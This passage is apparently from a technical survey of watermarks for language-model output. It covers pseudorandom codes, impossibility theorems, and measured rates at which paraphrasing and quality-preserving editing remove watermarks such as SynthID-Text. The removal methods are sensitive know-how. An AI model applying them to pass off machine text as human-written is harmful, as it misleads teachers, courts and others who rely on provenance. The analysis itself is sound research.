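Wang and colleagues found that, even without an attack, their tests detected the watermark only when the text was hard to read. They generated 1,024-token answers with a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using checks of three or four symbols. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the key-holder couldn't detect the watermark. At 1.4, the key-holder detected it in 60% of the answers, but the text was hard to read and often mixed languages. At 1.6 and 1.8, detection improved, but the text became almost unreadable.

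The measurements from Llama-2-7B help explain this. With 44.5% mismatches, a three-symbol check comes out even only about 50.07% of the time. The DeepSeek test used about 17,500 checks, and with that many, the share that come out even varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points. The expected excess over 50%, about 0.07 points, would be less than a fifth of that.

The attacks therefore had to run on text generated at a temperature of 1.8. The key-recovery attack detected 61% of the watermarked texts with three-symbol checks and 98% with four-symbol checks, without false alarms. The attacks thus work when the watermark is readable. At ordinary temperatures, texts of this length carry too little signal to read the watermark reliably, which is a more immediate problem than its lack of secrecy.

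### The permuted Reed–Solomon code at real lengths

In this code, each codeword consists of the values of a polynomial with k coefficients at n points. A larger k makes the code harder to recognise without the key, but also harder to decode.

Each value takes L binary choices in the text and survives only if all L match. If a share p of the choices mismatch before any editing, a value survives with probability ρ = (1 − p)^L. For Llama-2-7B with a minimum probability of 0.2 and L = 6, about 35% of the values survive.

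The standard decoder requires k to be at most about nρ². Since L bits can distinguish only 2^L values, n can be at most 2^L + 1, which makes nρ² at most about [2(1 − p)²]^L. If p is above 29.3%, the bracketed term is less than 1, and longer answers don't help. For both models, p is above 29.3% unless the operator skips the most predictable choices.

Liu and Sakzad measured how many watermarked answers under one key an observer without the key must collect before comparisons between pairs of answers reveal the watermark. If D is the average evidence in nats from one pair, the number of answers needed is

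T ≈ 6/√D, or about 6√2 · √(k!) / ρ^(2k) when n is close to its maximum.

For a fixed k, noise helps hide the code, since a smaller ρ increases T. But noise also limits how large k can be, so the table gives T at the largest k the decoder can handle. The first figure in each cell is for a code that must tolerate editing that replaces a further 10% of its values, and the second is for 20%.

| Model and minimum probability | Answers needed at 300 words | Answers needed at 500 words | Words per answer for T = 2^128 |
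|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.2 | 2^58 / 2^48 | 2^85 / 2^64 | 976 / 1,630 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 | 2^105 / 2^84 | 2^140 / 2^115 | 458 / 557 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.2 | 2^32 / 2^29 | 2^42 / 2^39 | 3,493 / 4,423 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.3 | 2^53 / 2^44 | 2^70 / 2^55 | 1,170 / 1,429 |

Watermarks that tolerate more editing are less secret at every length in the table. For GPT-2 at 300 words and a minimum of 0.2, a watermark that tolerates 20% replacements is about a thousand times easier to find than one that tolerates 10%.

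The weakest case, 2^29, is about 540 million answers. A popular chatbot produces that many, but an outsider would have to collect 540 million answers generated under the same key and compare about 2^57 pairs. An operator could change keys before reaching that number, but the detector would then have to try every old key.

The 2^128 target is also stricter here than usual, because T counts answers instead of operations. Comparing all the pairs among 2^61 answers would already take about 2^128 operations, and nobody could collect that many answers. But these figures are for one test, and a better one may exist.

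Liu and Sakzad calculated the figures in the table from their theory. They ran the test only on very small codes, with 17 values per codeword. With two or three coefficients, it separated watermarked from ordinary text almost perfectly using 1,000 GPT-2 answers or 500 Llama answers, and the measured effort mostly matched the predictions to within 0.3 bits. They gave the test the positions of the skipped choices, which a real observer might not know. They haven't yet tested the variants of the code that survive insertions and deletions.

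None of this refutes the asymptotic conjecture, under which no efficient program can recognise the code from any number of answers that grows as a fixed power of n. The conjecture lets k grow as n^(1/5). If half the values survive, the formula for T gives:

- about 2^34 answers, or n², for n = 100,000 and k = 10;
- about 2^74 answers, or n^3.4, for n = 3.2 million and k = 20;
- about 2^163 answers, or n^6, for n = 102 million and k = 40.

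The exponent keeps growing as n increases, so no fixed power of n is enough for this test. But a 300-word answer has room for only about a hundred values, and at that length the exponent has barely grown.

### Why generic cryptography is not enough

Operators would have more confidence in these codes if their secrecy followed from the security of any good cipher. But Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, proved that black-box constructions from almost any generic cryptographic tool, including one-way functions and public-key encryption, can't give a binary pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random errors. A black-box construction uses the tool only through its inputs and outputs, and its security proof treats the tool the same way.

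The proof starts with an encoder and decoder that share a secret random function, which is useful only if both apply it to the same input. As with hashes of recent text, noise usually changes a long input, and a short one soon repeats across answers.

Garg and colleagues prove that no other way of computing the input avoids this dilemma. If the decoder would rarely choose a particular input on random text, noise makes it very unlikely that the encoder and decoder both choose it. The decoder chooses only a few inputs often, so the key can list the function's outputs for them. The shared function is then unnecessary, but without it the code would have to keep a fixed-length key secret from an adversary with unlimited computing time, which is impossible.

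The barrier disappears if the error rate shrinks as the code grows. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, showed that one-way functions are then enough to build the code. The encoder writes many blocks, each with a random string and its image under a keyed function, and the decoder needs just one block to arrive intact. The error rate in language model text doesn't shrink this way, because sampling alone causes a constant rate of mismatches.

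Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025), in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*, proved a similar barrier for binary codes and a class of tools that includes random functions and trapdoor permutations, but found that with a large alphabet, one-way functions can give codes that tolerate high error rates. This is possible because a single symbol can hold a whole block, so errors elsewhere leave it intact. The exception is little help for ordinary text, which has about one bit of entropy per word according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*.

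The barriers mean that a code for noisy text needs either an assumption with suitable structure or a proof that relies on the inner workings of the tools it uses, though they don't show that any existing code is insecure. Confidence in a code then depends on how long and how hard people have tried to break its particular assumption. Learning parity with noise is among the most prominent assumptions in theoretical cryptography. The assumptions about planted structures and permuted codes have a shorter and more troubled history. A 2017 forerunner of the permuted codes conjecture, which scrambled codewords without adding noise, proved false for Reed–Solomon codes, and later versions added noise to block the attack.

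Ghentiyala and Guruswami offer another basis, which combines a known type of pseudorandom generator with an assumption about patterns hidden in random hypergraphs. This is useful in case the first basis fails, but the hidden patterns also have about log n elements, so the quasipolynomial search still applies.

### Codes based on McEliece encryption

Two constructions from June 2026 adapt Robert McEliece's 1978 public-key encryption scheme. Its public key is a scrambled generator matrix, a table that turns messages into codewords of an error-correcting code. The sender encodes a message with the table and adds errors. The receiver can undo the scrambling and correct the errors. The code should look to everyone else like a random one, which nobody can decode efficiently.

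The usual secrecy proof for a watermark requires the public table to look random, so an attack that can tell the table from a random one invalidates the proof, even if it decrypts nothing. In *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions*, Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026) found a polynomial-time attack of this kind on a scrambled code derived from Reed–Solomon codes. They therefore distort the table by multiplying it by another table with only a few ones in each row, and give heuristic evidence that the result resists even subexponential attacks.

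In the 2026 paper that also contains their chosen-ciphertext codes, Döttling and colleagues instead add sparse random errors to the table. The errors are meant to hide the algebraic structure that known attacks exploit, which would let designers choose from more kinds of code. The resulting pseudorandom code has a public encoding key, and they conjecture that it resists subexponential attacks.

Both assumptions are only months old, and research on the original McEliece scheme is still developing. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of assumptions meant to withstand quantum computers, refers to structural attacks on McEliece from 2024 to 2026. Those attacks don't necessarily work against the noisy or distorted versions, which are meant to remove the structure.

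The code of Dyseryn and colleagues tolerates substitutions in just under a sixth (16.7%) of its symbols. In Llama-2-7B, at a minimum probability of 0.2, sampling alone causes mismatches in 16.1% of the symbols, which is close to that limit. At a minimum of 0.3, an editor could change about another 6% of the symbols, but each token would carry only one bit of the codeword.

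## Impossibility theorems: how much rewriting no watermark survives

Anyone can remove a watermark by discarding the marked text and writing new text. Impossibility theorems show that some less drastic changes also defeat every sound watermark, including future ones.

### Replacing symbols at random

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit for text written in an alphabet of q symbols. A sound detector can't also withstand every independent change that affects slightly more than a fraction

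1 − 1/q

of the symbols. The limit is one half for binary symbols and 99.998% for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The proof considers an editor who redraws every symbol uniformly at random from an alphabet of q symbols. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so the editor changes a fraction 1 − 1/q of the text on average, and in a long text the fraction is almost never much higher. The edited text is a random string independent of the key. A sound detector must output no on almost every such string, so it cannot be robust to this editor.

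The argument holds however much computing power anyone has, and whether or not the detector has the prompt. Even a detector that flags up to half of all unrelated texts must miss at least about half of the texts edited in this way.

No detector can withstand every independent change at a rate above the threshold, because those changes include random redrawing, which no detector can withstand. Some other edits above the threshold can still be detected. For example, if an editor flips every bit of a binary codeword, the result disagrees with the codeword everywhere, and a detector could check for that.

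Detection is possible below the threshold. Francati and colleagues show this with a code whose only codeword is a random string that also serves as the secret key. The detector flags any string close enough to the key. With 10,000 bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. A detector that allows up to 4,500 differences still works after any changes to 45% of the bits, and an unrelated string causes a false alarm only if its number of differences is at least ten standard deviations below the average.

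This code would make a poor watermark because every answer would contain the same string. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes hide their codewords and still tolerate random substitutions in a share of symbols equally close to one half, which is the limit for any binary code. Golowich and Moitra's code tolerates edits to any constant share of symbols below 100%, which is consistent with the theorem because the code uses a large alphabet.

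A text edited at the threshold is gibberish, with a random token in every position, so the theorem doesn't directly threaten watermarks in readable text. It matters more when an edit preserves the content but scrambles the symbols that the code uses. For example, Francati and colleagues found that a routine image edit flipped about half the bits of a pseudorandom codeword without visibly changing the pictures, and detection failed in every one of more than a thousand tests. They note that removing a watermark from text, by contrast, usually takes extensive edits that also alter the content.

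### The cost of approaching the threshold

The theorem allows detection after any smaller share of random changes, but only if the text is long enough. Suppose each token makes one binary choice that agrees with a known seed bit 60% of the time, and an editor replaces half the tokens at random. The surviving tokens still agree 60% of the time and the new ones 50%, so overall agreement falls to 55%. At the error rates used earlier (one false alarm in a million and 5% misses), the required length rises from 1,013 choices to about 4,080.

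In general, replacing a share r of the tokens multiplies the excess over 50% by 1 − r, so the required length grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r)².

| Share of tokens replaced at random | Agreement with the seed | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1,013 |
| 25% | 57.5% | about 1,810 |
| 50% | 55% | about 4,080 |
| 75% | 52.5% | about 16,300 |
| 90% | 51% | about 102,000 |
| 99% | 50.1% | about 10 million |
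| All | 50% | No length is enough |

For a text of fixed length, the practical limit is well below the theoretical one. The watermark in an answer with 1,000 such choices is barely detectable even before anyone edits the text. The figures also assume that the detector has the seed and that the surviving tokens stay aligned with it.

### What the key-holder and an outsider can learn

*Catch-22* (Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay, ICML 2026) describes a similar relationship in terms of KL divergence. It compares a verifier who holds the key with an observer who doesn't. Both try to distinguish marked from unmarked text, and the divergence limits how much evidence each can collect.

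If editing is modeled as noise, the evidence from watermarks placed in individual tokens shrinks quadratically with the edit rate. In the example above, a choice that agrees with the seed 60% of the time gives the key-holder 0.029 bits of evidence, and one that agrees 55% of the time gives 0.0072 bits, about a quarter as much. This is because the divergence is about 2δ²/ln 2 bits for a small excess δ over 50%.

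An operator can compensate by making the watermark stronger, but in schemes that change the token probabilities, this also makes it more visible. In the earlier green-list example, with two words of probability 0.9 and 0.1, someone who knows the colours and the model's probabilities gets about 0.15 bits of evidence per choice, while someone who knows only the probabilities gets about 0.026 bits.

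Suppose the operator expects editors to replace half the tokens and wants to restore the key-holder's evidence. If the boost to the green tokens' scores is small, doubling it roughly quadruples that evidence, which is enough to offset the edits, but it also multiplies the outsider's evidence by about 16. Editing doesn't weaken the outsider's evidence, because the outsider can request fresh, unedited answers from the model.

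Sentence-level watermarks, which hide the signal in the meaning of each sentence, degrade differently from token-level ones. *Catch-22* measures the damage by how often editing changes the hidden value. Suppose each sentence has a weak binary signal, and a paraphrase replaces 70% of the words but changes the hidden value in only 10% of the sentences. A token-level watermark would keep about 0.3², or 9%, of its evidence, while a sentence-level one would keep about (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%.

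A 300-word answer has only about 15 sentences. Even if all 15 hidden values matched the key, about one in 33,000 unrelated texts would match equally well, far more than one in a million.

In tests with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the results under paraphrasing agreed with the theory. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay compared eight families of watermarks and proposed choosing among them according to how much editing the operator expects. Their rule scored highest on a measure that combines detection performance with a reward for stealth. But the operator has to estimate the amount of editing before releasing the text, and the same prompt may come from a student who submits the answer unchanged or from one who rewrites it.

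*Catch-22* concludes that no watermark can fully achieve robustness, stealth and reliable verification at once. Distortion-free schemes also face this trade-off if the operator reuses a fixed-length key, because evidence of the watermark builds up across answers, even though a single answer gives an outsider none.

Pseudorandom codes don't remove this evidence but are meant to make it require too much computation to find. *Catch-22* allows for this. It treats its bounds as limits on information and notes that whether observers can reach them depends on their access. But pseudorandomness doesn't protect the key-holder's signal from editing. An operator who wants a hidden watermark to withstand more editing has to use longer texts, because a stronger statistical trace would expose the watermark.

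### Another answer of the same quality

Random replacement ruins the text, so a theorem about edits that preserve its quality would be more useful. *Fragile by Design* treats paraphrasing as a game between the watermark's designer and an adversary. It proves that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. For imperfect paraphrasing, it measures how much meaning the text must lose for an editor to remove the watermark.

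In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024) observed that an editor may not need to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants a good grade, for example, can submit a different essay of the same quality instead of a paraphrase of the model's. They call a watermark strong if no efficient editor can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it has to survive only a specified set of changes.

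Suppose a function Q gives each answer to a prompt a quality score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about the editor:

- **Judging quality.** The editor can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
- **Small changes that mix.** The editor can make random small changes, each of which has some minimum chance of preserving quality. By accepting only those that do, the editor can eventually get from any good answer to any other, and after enough changes the starting point no longer affects where the text ends up.

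The second assumption describes a random walk on a graph whose points are good answers and whose links join answers one small change apart. If the walk can reach every point and doesn't get caught in a regular cycle, the probability of being at each point settles towards a fixed value. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

After the walk has mixed, the final answer y follows a distribution π(y) that depends on the prompt and the kinds of changes but not on the secret key. Soundness limits the share of keys under which the detector flags any particular text to α, the false-alarm rate. The probability that it flags the final answer is therefore

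Σ π(y) · Pr[the detector flags y] ≤ α,

plus a small error if the walk hasn't fully mixed. To the detector, the edited answer looks like any text written without the key. The reasoning is the same as for random redrawing, except that the result is a random good answer instead of gibberish.

In its simplest version, the theorem gives the editor a success rate of about (1 − α)/2, where α is the false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, that is 45%. The rate is halved because this version assumes good mixing only among answers of at least median quality, which are about half of the answers an editor might start with. If mixing also holds at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 − α, the highest possible. The number of changes the editor needs to make is proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change preserves quality.

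The editor doesn't need the key, the unmarked model or even knowledge of which scheme the operator uses. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average detection scores of three published watermarks to statistically insignificant levels, with only a small loss of text quality as judged by GPT-4.

Some prompts don't satisfy the assumptions. If a mathematical problem has one solution and the prompt fixes its format, an editor has no other good answer to move to, but the model can't embed a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a watermark needs a large set of good answers from which the key selects a small part, and that this set also contains other answers for an editor to move to. This shows that other good answers exist, but not that small changes can reach them quickly.

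### How quickly the changes mix

The mixing time is at most proportional to

1/(1 − g) · ln(1/(π_min · ε)),

where π_min is the probability of the least likely good answer, ε is the permitted error, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the walk loses its memory. (Technically, it is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, in absolute value.) Even with 2^200 equally likely good answers and an error of 1%, the logarithm is only about 143. The factor 1/(1 − g) could be ten or could be astronomically large, and nobody can calculate it for real text.

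In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested mixing indirectly. They started with two answers to the same prompt, changed one many times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the changes had mixed, the model would have done no better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right answer in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the remaining 53. Some texts had gone through 1,000 word-level changes.

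This is strong evidence that the walks hadn't mixed, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the editors would succeed. But it doesn't show that the watermarks survived, because a story can still be traced by its characters and plot after every sentence has changed and no token-level signal remains. Some of the editors removed the watermark without mixing, so mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary.

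### Separate islands of good answers

Small changes may never lead from one good answer to another. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits. Some of the intermediate versions would probably be muddled, and an editor who rejected them all could not finish. They suggest that good answers may form separate groups, though an editor could still move between them by accepting temporary drops in quality or making larger changes.

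Islands would invalidate the theorem as stated, but they help the watermark only if there are very many. Suppose there are m islands, and the editor's changes mix fully over the island where the original answer lies. The edited answer then depends on the key only through which island it is on. If the detector flags any fixed text under at most a share α of keys, it flags a random answer from any particular island with probability at most α. Summing this bound over the m islands shows that the detector flags the edited answer with probability at most mα.

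With 1,000 islands and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the detector would catch at most one edited answer in 1,000. To be reliable, the watermark would need about a million islands, or 20 bits of entropy in features such as the plot or the line of argument. The operator would also have to steer those features with the key and read them from the finished text, which token-level schemes aren't designed to do.

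### Judging quality

Zhang and colleagues justify the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is no harder than writing one. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automated judges with people on 795 edited texts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Human judges thought about a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse. Such mistakes can add up over a long series of edits.

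In tests on the green-list watermark and two schemes that use the meaning of the preceding text, quality-controlled editing removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. After people reviewed a sample of the successes, the estimate fell to about 10%, because nearly 60% of the reviewed texts had lost quality. No combination of watermark and editing method succeeded in more than half of cases after review.

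These rates depend on the detection threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if its score fell below two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of unmarked texts exceed that level. An operator who accepts only one false alarm in a million would need a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, and some of the texts counted as still marked would then escape detection.

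The human review was also small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method. And all three watermarks change token probabilities, so the results don't show how undetectable schemes would perform.

### Cost and more capable models

Editing with repeated checks can be slow. One method that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested took 213 seconds for each change to a document, so 100 changes would take about six hours. Zhang and colleagues describe their own method as inefficient and present generality as its main advantage. Several hours of computing may cost a student more than they would gain from removing the mark from a single essay. Someone removing marks from thousands of articles would pay more but may also have more money.

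The theorem is interesting only if the editor lacks an unmarked model that writes equally well, since otherwise the editor could use that model instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked that the model they used for small changes couldn't write comparable answers on its own. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked answer to that model's answer in all 40 comparisons.

They expect progress in AI to help the editor more than the operator, because more capable models should be better at judging quality and making suitable changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that checking text may be harder for language models than writing it, since their training rewards plausible text. But they acknowledge that better judges could make removal practical. The judges they tested were 2024 models or versions of them, so the 77.4% score isn't a good estimate of what current models can do.

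Zhang and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a prompt has N good answers and the user adds an arbitrary condition that only about one of them meets. A model that could satisfy the condition would have no choice of answers in which to hide a watermark. They stress that the models of the time couldn't satisfy such conditions.

However, greater ability may not be enough. With 2^200 good answers, no computer could find the right one by trial and error, so the condition would have to be one the model can solve directly. A milder condition would lower the entropy but might leave enough for a watermark.

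The experiments also showed that low entropy sometimes makes removal unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found that the schemes often failed to produce a detectable watermark with the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

### What weak watermarks are still good for

Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still be useful. A detector that recognises copied or lightly edited text could help developers keep machine-written text out of training data, since most people who publish such text have no reason to remove the mark. It could also make cheating or spreading misinformation less convenient. They also point out that when a document's source is what matters, cryptography can establish it whether or not a machine wrote the text.

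Christ, Gunn and Zamir reached the related conclusion in 2023 that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable. An undetectable scheme has to leave short, predictable text unmarked, so a user who makes enough requests can always obtain unmarked text from the model. This may take far more requests than getting the answer normally.

The argument of Christ, Gunn and Zamir applies only to undetectable schemes and requires a user with repeated access to the model, but it doesn't assume that anyone can judge quality or that small changes mix. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also covers visible watermarks, and its editor can work on a single answer without further access to the watermarked model. An operator could make the first kind of removal harder by limiting the number of requests, but this would not hinder the second.

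### Unremovability in another sense

*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) presents one watermark for models that only the operator can run and another for open models. The paper calls the second unremovable, which doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because the paper defines removal differently.

At each step, the scheme for closed models randomly splits the vocabulary into two colours, with half the tokens in each. It ranks the tokens of each colour by probability and pairs those of equal rank. A random bit in the key decides which colour gains. In each pair, the scheme moves probability to the token of that colour from the other token, in an amount equal to the probability of the less likely token.

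With only two tokens, this gives the same probabilities as the seed-bit rule, and the scheme is also distortion-free. Preserving the distribution of the whole text exactly requires a key as long as the text. Abdalla and Vershynin acknowledge that this leaves detection vulnerable to insertions and deletions. Reusing parts of the key would help but would reduce quality somewhat.

In the scheme for open models, the adversary can see the altered probabilities of every token and tries to recover the original ones. At each step, the program changes the token scores by adding noise drawn from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions. The centres of these distributions are shifted in opposite directions along a secret pattern that involves only k of the d tokens in the vocabulary.

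Someone with unlimited computing time could detect this pattern from about k log d samples of the noise. Under a conjecture from theoretical computer science, efficient algorithms need about k² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Abdalla and Vershynin choose k large enough that k² exceeds the number of tokens in the text, which prevents an efficient adversary from learning the noise distribution accurately enough to undo the change.

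But an editor who rewrites the finished text doesn't need to know the original probabilities. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the editor can replace the words themselves, which the unremovability proof doesn't cover. It is also unclear how a freely distributed model could add secret noise at each step without giving its users the key.

For realistic vocabularies, there is also no text length at which both of the scheme's guarantees apply. The unremovability proof requires the text to have far fewer tokens than the vocabulary, which typically means fewer than 50,000. The detection proof requires about 1.8 billion tokens for a false-alarm rate of one in a million, if the most likely token has an average probability of 0.7 and the noise is as strong as the proof permits. A better analysis could greatly reduce the detection requirement, but the two limits differ by a factor of more than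 35,000.

### The edits that constructions tolerate

Every robustness guarantee for the undetectable schemes holds only if the editing is limited in some way, and the limits can be strict. For the watermark from *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, the earlier estimate of 0.8% would allow only three edits in a 400-token answer, even if the guarantee applied to texts that short.

Tolerating different kinds of edits at once is harder. Mazor and colleagues show that a binary pseudorandom code would give an undetectable watermark for low-entropy text if it withstood both adversarial substitutions in nearly half its symbols and random deletions of nearly all of them. The watermark would tolerate random substitutions in just under half the tokens and random deletions at any constant rate below 100%. But no known binary code withstands high rates of both.

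Even that watermark would not be strong in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, because its guarantee would cover only random edits up to a fixed share of the text. The editor in their theorem can make any number of changes and chooses which to keep according to quality. Each change may affect only a few words, but after enough of them the text may share no more wording with the original than a new answer to the same prompt would.

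## Experiments with paraphrase and evidence from deployed watermarks

A paraphrase keeps most of a text's meaning but changes its words and often their order. The proofs for undetectable schemes cover random or strictly limited edits, so they guarantee little against paraphrasing, which any chat model will do on request. Researchers therefore have to measure by experiment how often a watermark survives, and each experiment tests a particular watermark against a particular paraphraser.

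### Watermarks in the choice of words

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMark*, compared ten earlier watermarks with one of their own. They watermarked 500 texts from each of two datasets, web pages and book summaries, using OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. Two small specialised models and an early general chat model then paraphrased the texts. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's web texts that the detectors still caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

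| Watermark | Unedited | After the two specialised paraphrasers | After the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 85.6% and 79.2% | 54.2% |
| Gumbel-max, better of two versions | 98.6% | 71.2% and 66.2% | 40.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 47.0% and 31.4% | 7.4% |
| SemStamp (sentence-level) | 92.5% | 80.9% and 77.9% | 69.2% |
| PMark (sentence-level), exact version | 100% | 93.0% and 93.6% | 95.2% |
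| PMark, cheaper version | 99.7% | 90.8% and 91.3% | 92.0% |

SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use, did worst of the schemes in the table, whichever paraphraser was used. When the chat model paraphrased book summaries, only 3% of SynthID-Text's marks remained detectable.

The results also depend heavily on the text. With OPT-1.3B, the detector caught the green-list watermark in every web text and book summary before paraphrasing. After one of the specialised paraphrasers had rewritten them, it still caught the watermark in 89.3% of the web texts but in only 1.4% of the book summaries. A false-alarm rate of 1% is far too high for accusing students, and a stricter threshold would lower most of the figures in the table.

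A high detection rate shows only that these three paraphrasers failed, and a better one might succeed. The paraphrasers also had only one attempt at each text. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of removing the watermark, an editor who could check each result against the detector would need about 14 attempts for a 50% chance of removing it.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which considers watermarks as courtroom evidence, reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts that the detector had recognised, and from every recognised green-list text. The detector had recognised only 20% of the SynthID texts before paraphrasing, far fewer than in the tests by Huo and colleagues, so it caught about 0.3% of all SynthID texts afterwards. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment with milder results, in which detection of SynthID fell to 49.8%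 after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

The probabilistic-automata scheme of Wang and Shang is instead designed to withstand word-level edits. The operator arranges states in a ring and gives each state its own random number for every token in the vocabulary. For each token of text, the program moves forward a random number of states, from 1 to d, and picks the token by the Gumbel-max rule with the new state's numbers. The detector searches for the path round the ring that best fits the text, with a fixed penalty for each token it skips or treats as missing.

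With d = 2, every token doubles the number of possible paths, so even a 50-token answer can follow about 2^50 paths from each starting state. With d = 1, each state has only one path, and at full numerical precision the generator matches the one Kuditipudi and colleagues built.

Wang and Shang tested the scheme on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B by randomly substituting, deleting or inserting tokens in 50-token texts. On the Llama model, the version with d = 1 did slightly better than the older scheme against all three kinds of edit. Since the generators are equivalent, the gain probably comes from the more flexible detector. That detector takes about 8 seconds on a 256-token text, compared with 34 minutes for Wang and Shang's own faster implementation of the older scheme. On unedited texts, the version with d = 2, which provides the extra variety, detected more watermarked texts at a 1% false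 alarm rate than the d = 1 version. However, in unedited texts of up to 20 tokens, its true key stood out slightly less clearly from random keys.

For the edited texts, the paper reports p-values, which measure how often a random key fits the text as well as the true one, but not detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each p-value came from a comparison with 10,000 random keys, so it couldn't fall below about one in 10,000. Wang and Shang did not test paraphrasing, which they consider out of scope. They also didn't test their undetectable construction, whose proof relies on a sparse version of learning parity with noise.

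### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

A watermark can also influence what each sentence means. These schemes use a text encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

SemStamp, an early scheme from 2023, divides the space of sentence vectors into regions and uses the key to label some of them green. The language model writes candidate sentences until one has a vector in a green region. A paraphrase may replace most of a sentence's words, but it should leave the sentence's vector close to where it was, and usually in the same region.

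Huo and colleagues prove that SemStamp distorts the text unless all regions are equally likely. Suppose the next sentence has a 90% chance of falling in region A and a 10% chance of falling in region B, and the key makes one of them green at random. SemStamp then always outputs a sentence from the green region, so region B's probability, averaged over keys, rises from 10% to 50%.

PMark avoids this by dividing the candidate sentences instead of the space. The language model writes 64 candidates for each sentence. The program ranks them by how closely their vectors align with a secret random vector, and a bit from the key determines whether it keeps the upper or lower half. It repeats this halving with three more secret vectors and key bits, then picks one of the four remaining candidates at random. Averaged over the key bits, each candidate has the same 1 in 64 chance of selection, so the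 chosen sentence follows the model's own distribution.

The detector needs the positions of the dividing lines to read the mark. In the exact version, it finds them by having the model write another 64 candidates for every sentence, which requires both the model and the prompt. The version that takes less computation assumes that the dividing line is always at zero, so its detector needs neither. But its generator chooses the candidate that best matches the key, and it no longer exactly preserves the distribution.

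A 300-word answer has about 15 sentences, so a watermark with one bit per sentence can't achieve a false-alarm rate of one in a million. PMark uses four bits per sentence, or about 60 bits in total, and its detector can achieve that rate by requiring about 49 matches if the bits are independent in unmarked text.

The good results after paraphrasing go well beyond what Huo and colleagues prove. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that a paraphrase destroys one bit, based on how far the paraphrase can move the sentence's vector and how many sentences lie near the dividing line. They found that most alignment scores lie within 0.08 of zero. If the dividing line is at zero, the bound becomes useless once the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors falls below about 0.997, where 1 means the same direction. An ordinary paraphrase can easily change the vector by more than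 that, but most of the change is probably at right angles to any one secret vector, so the bit often survives.

Sentence-level schemes have less entropy to work with. If each text has one definite meaning, then

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning),

where H is entropy. Suppose a prompt allows two equally likely meanings for the next sentence and 16 equally likely ways to word each. The sentence has five bits of entropy, but only one of them concerns its meaning. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning and redraws the wording can destroy anything stored in the other four.

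When a user asks for a summary of a particular report, or for the cause of an eclipse, the request determines most of the answer's meaning. PMark can still divide 64 candidates that all mean the same thing, but only by small differences in wording, which a paraphrase may reverse. The experiments used web texts and book summaries, so their results may be more favourable than results on factual questions would be.

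None of these schemes has a proof of undetectability. PMark's theorem covers a single sentence, averaged over keys. If the operator uses the same vectors and bits for every answer, the opening sentences of all answers to one prompt come from the same small part of the range of meanings, and an observer with many answers could notice this.

A newer scheme, *SAMark* (2026), is designed for paraphrasers that rewrite whole paragraphs and can merge, split or reorder sentences. It is not formally guaranteed to be distortion-free, because its filters change which sentences the model is likely to produce. It also generates several candidates for each sentence, which makes it slower than a token-level scheme. At equal detectability, PMark generated 12 to 16 tokens for every token it kept, and SemStamp generated about 99.

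### How SynthID-Text works

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains the procedure. A keyed function of the last few tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a value for each layer of the tournament. The program draws candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them up. The candidate with the higher value wins each match, and the winners compete in the next layer on that layer's values, until one token remains.

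According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), the default is 30 layers with two candidates per match. Played out literally, this would take 2^30 draws, or about a billion for each token. But the program can calculate the outcome directly. If the values are 0 or 1 and ties are settled by a coin flip, one layer changes the probability p(x) of token x to

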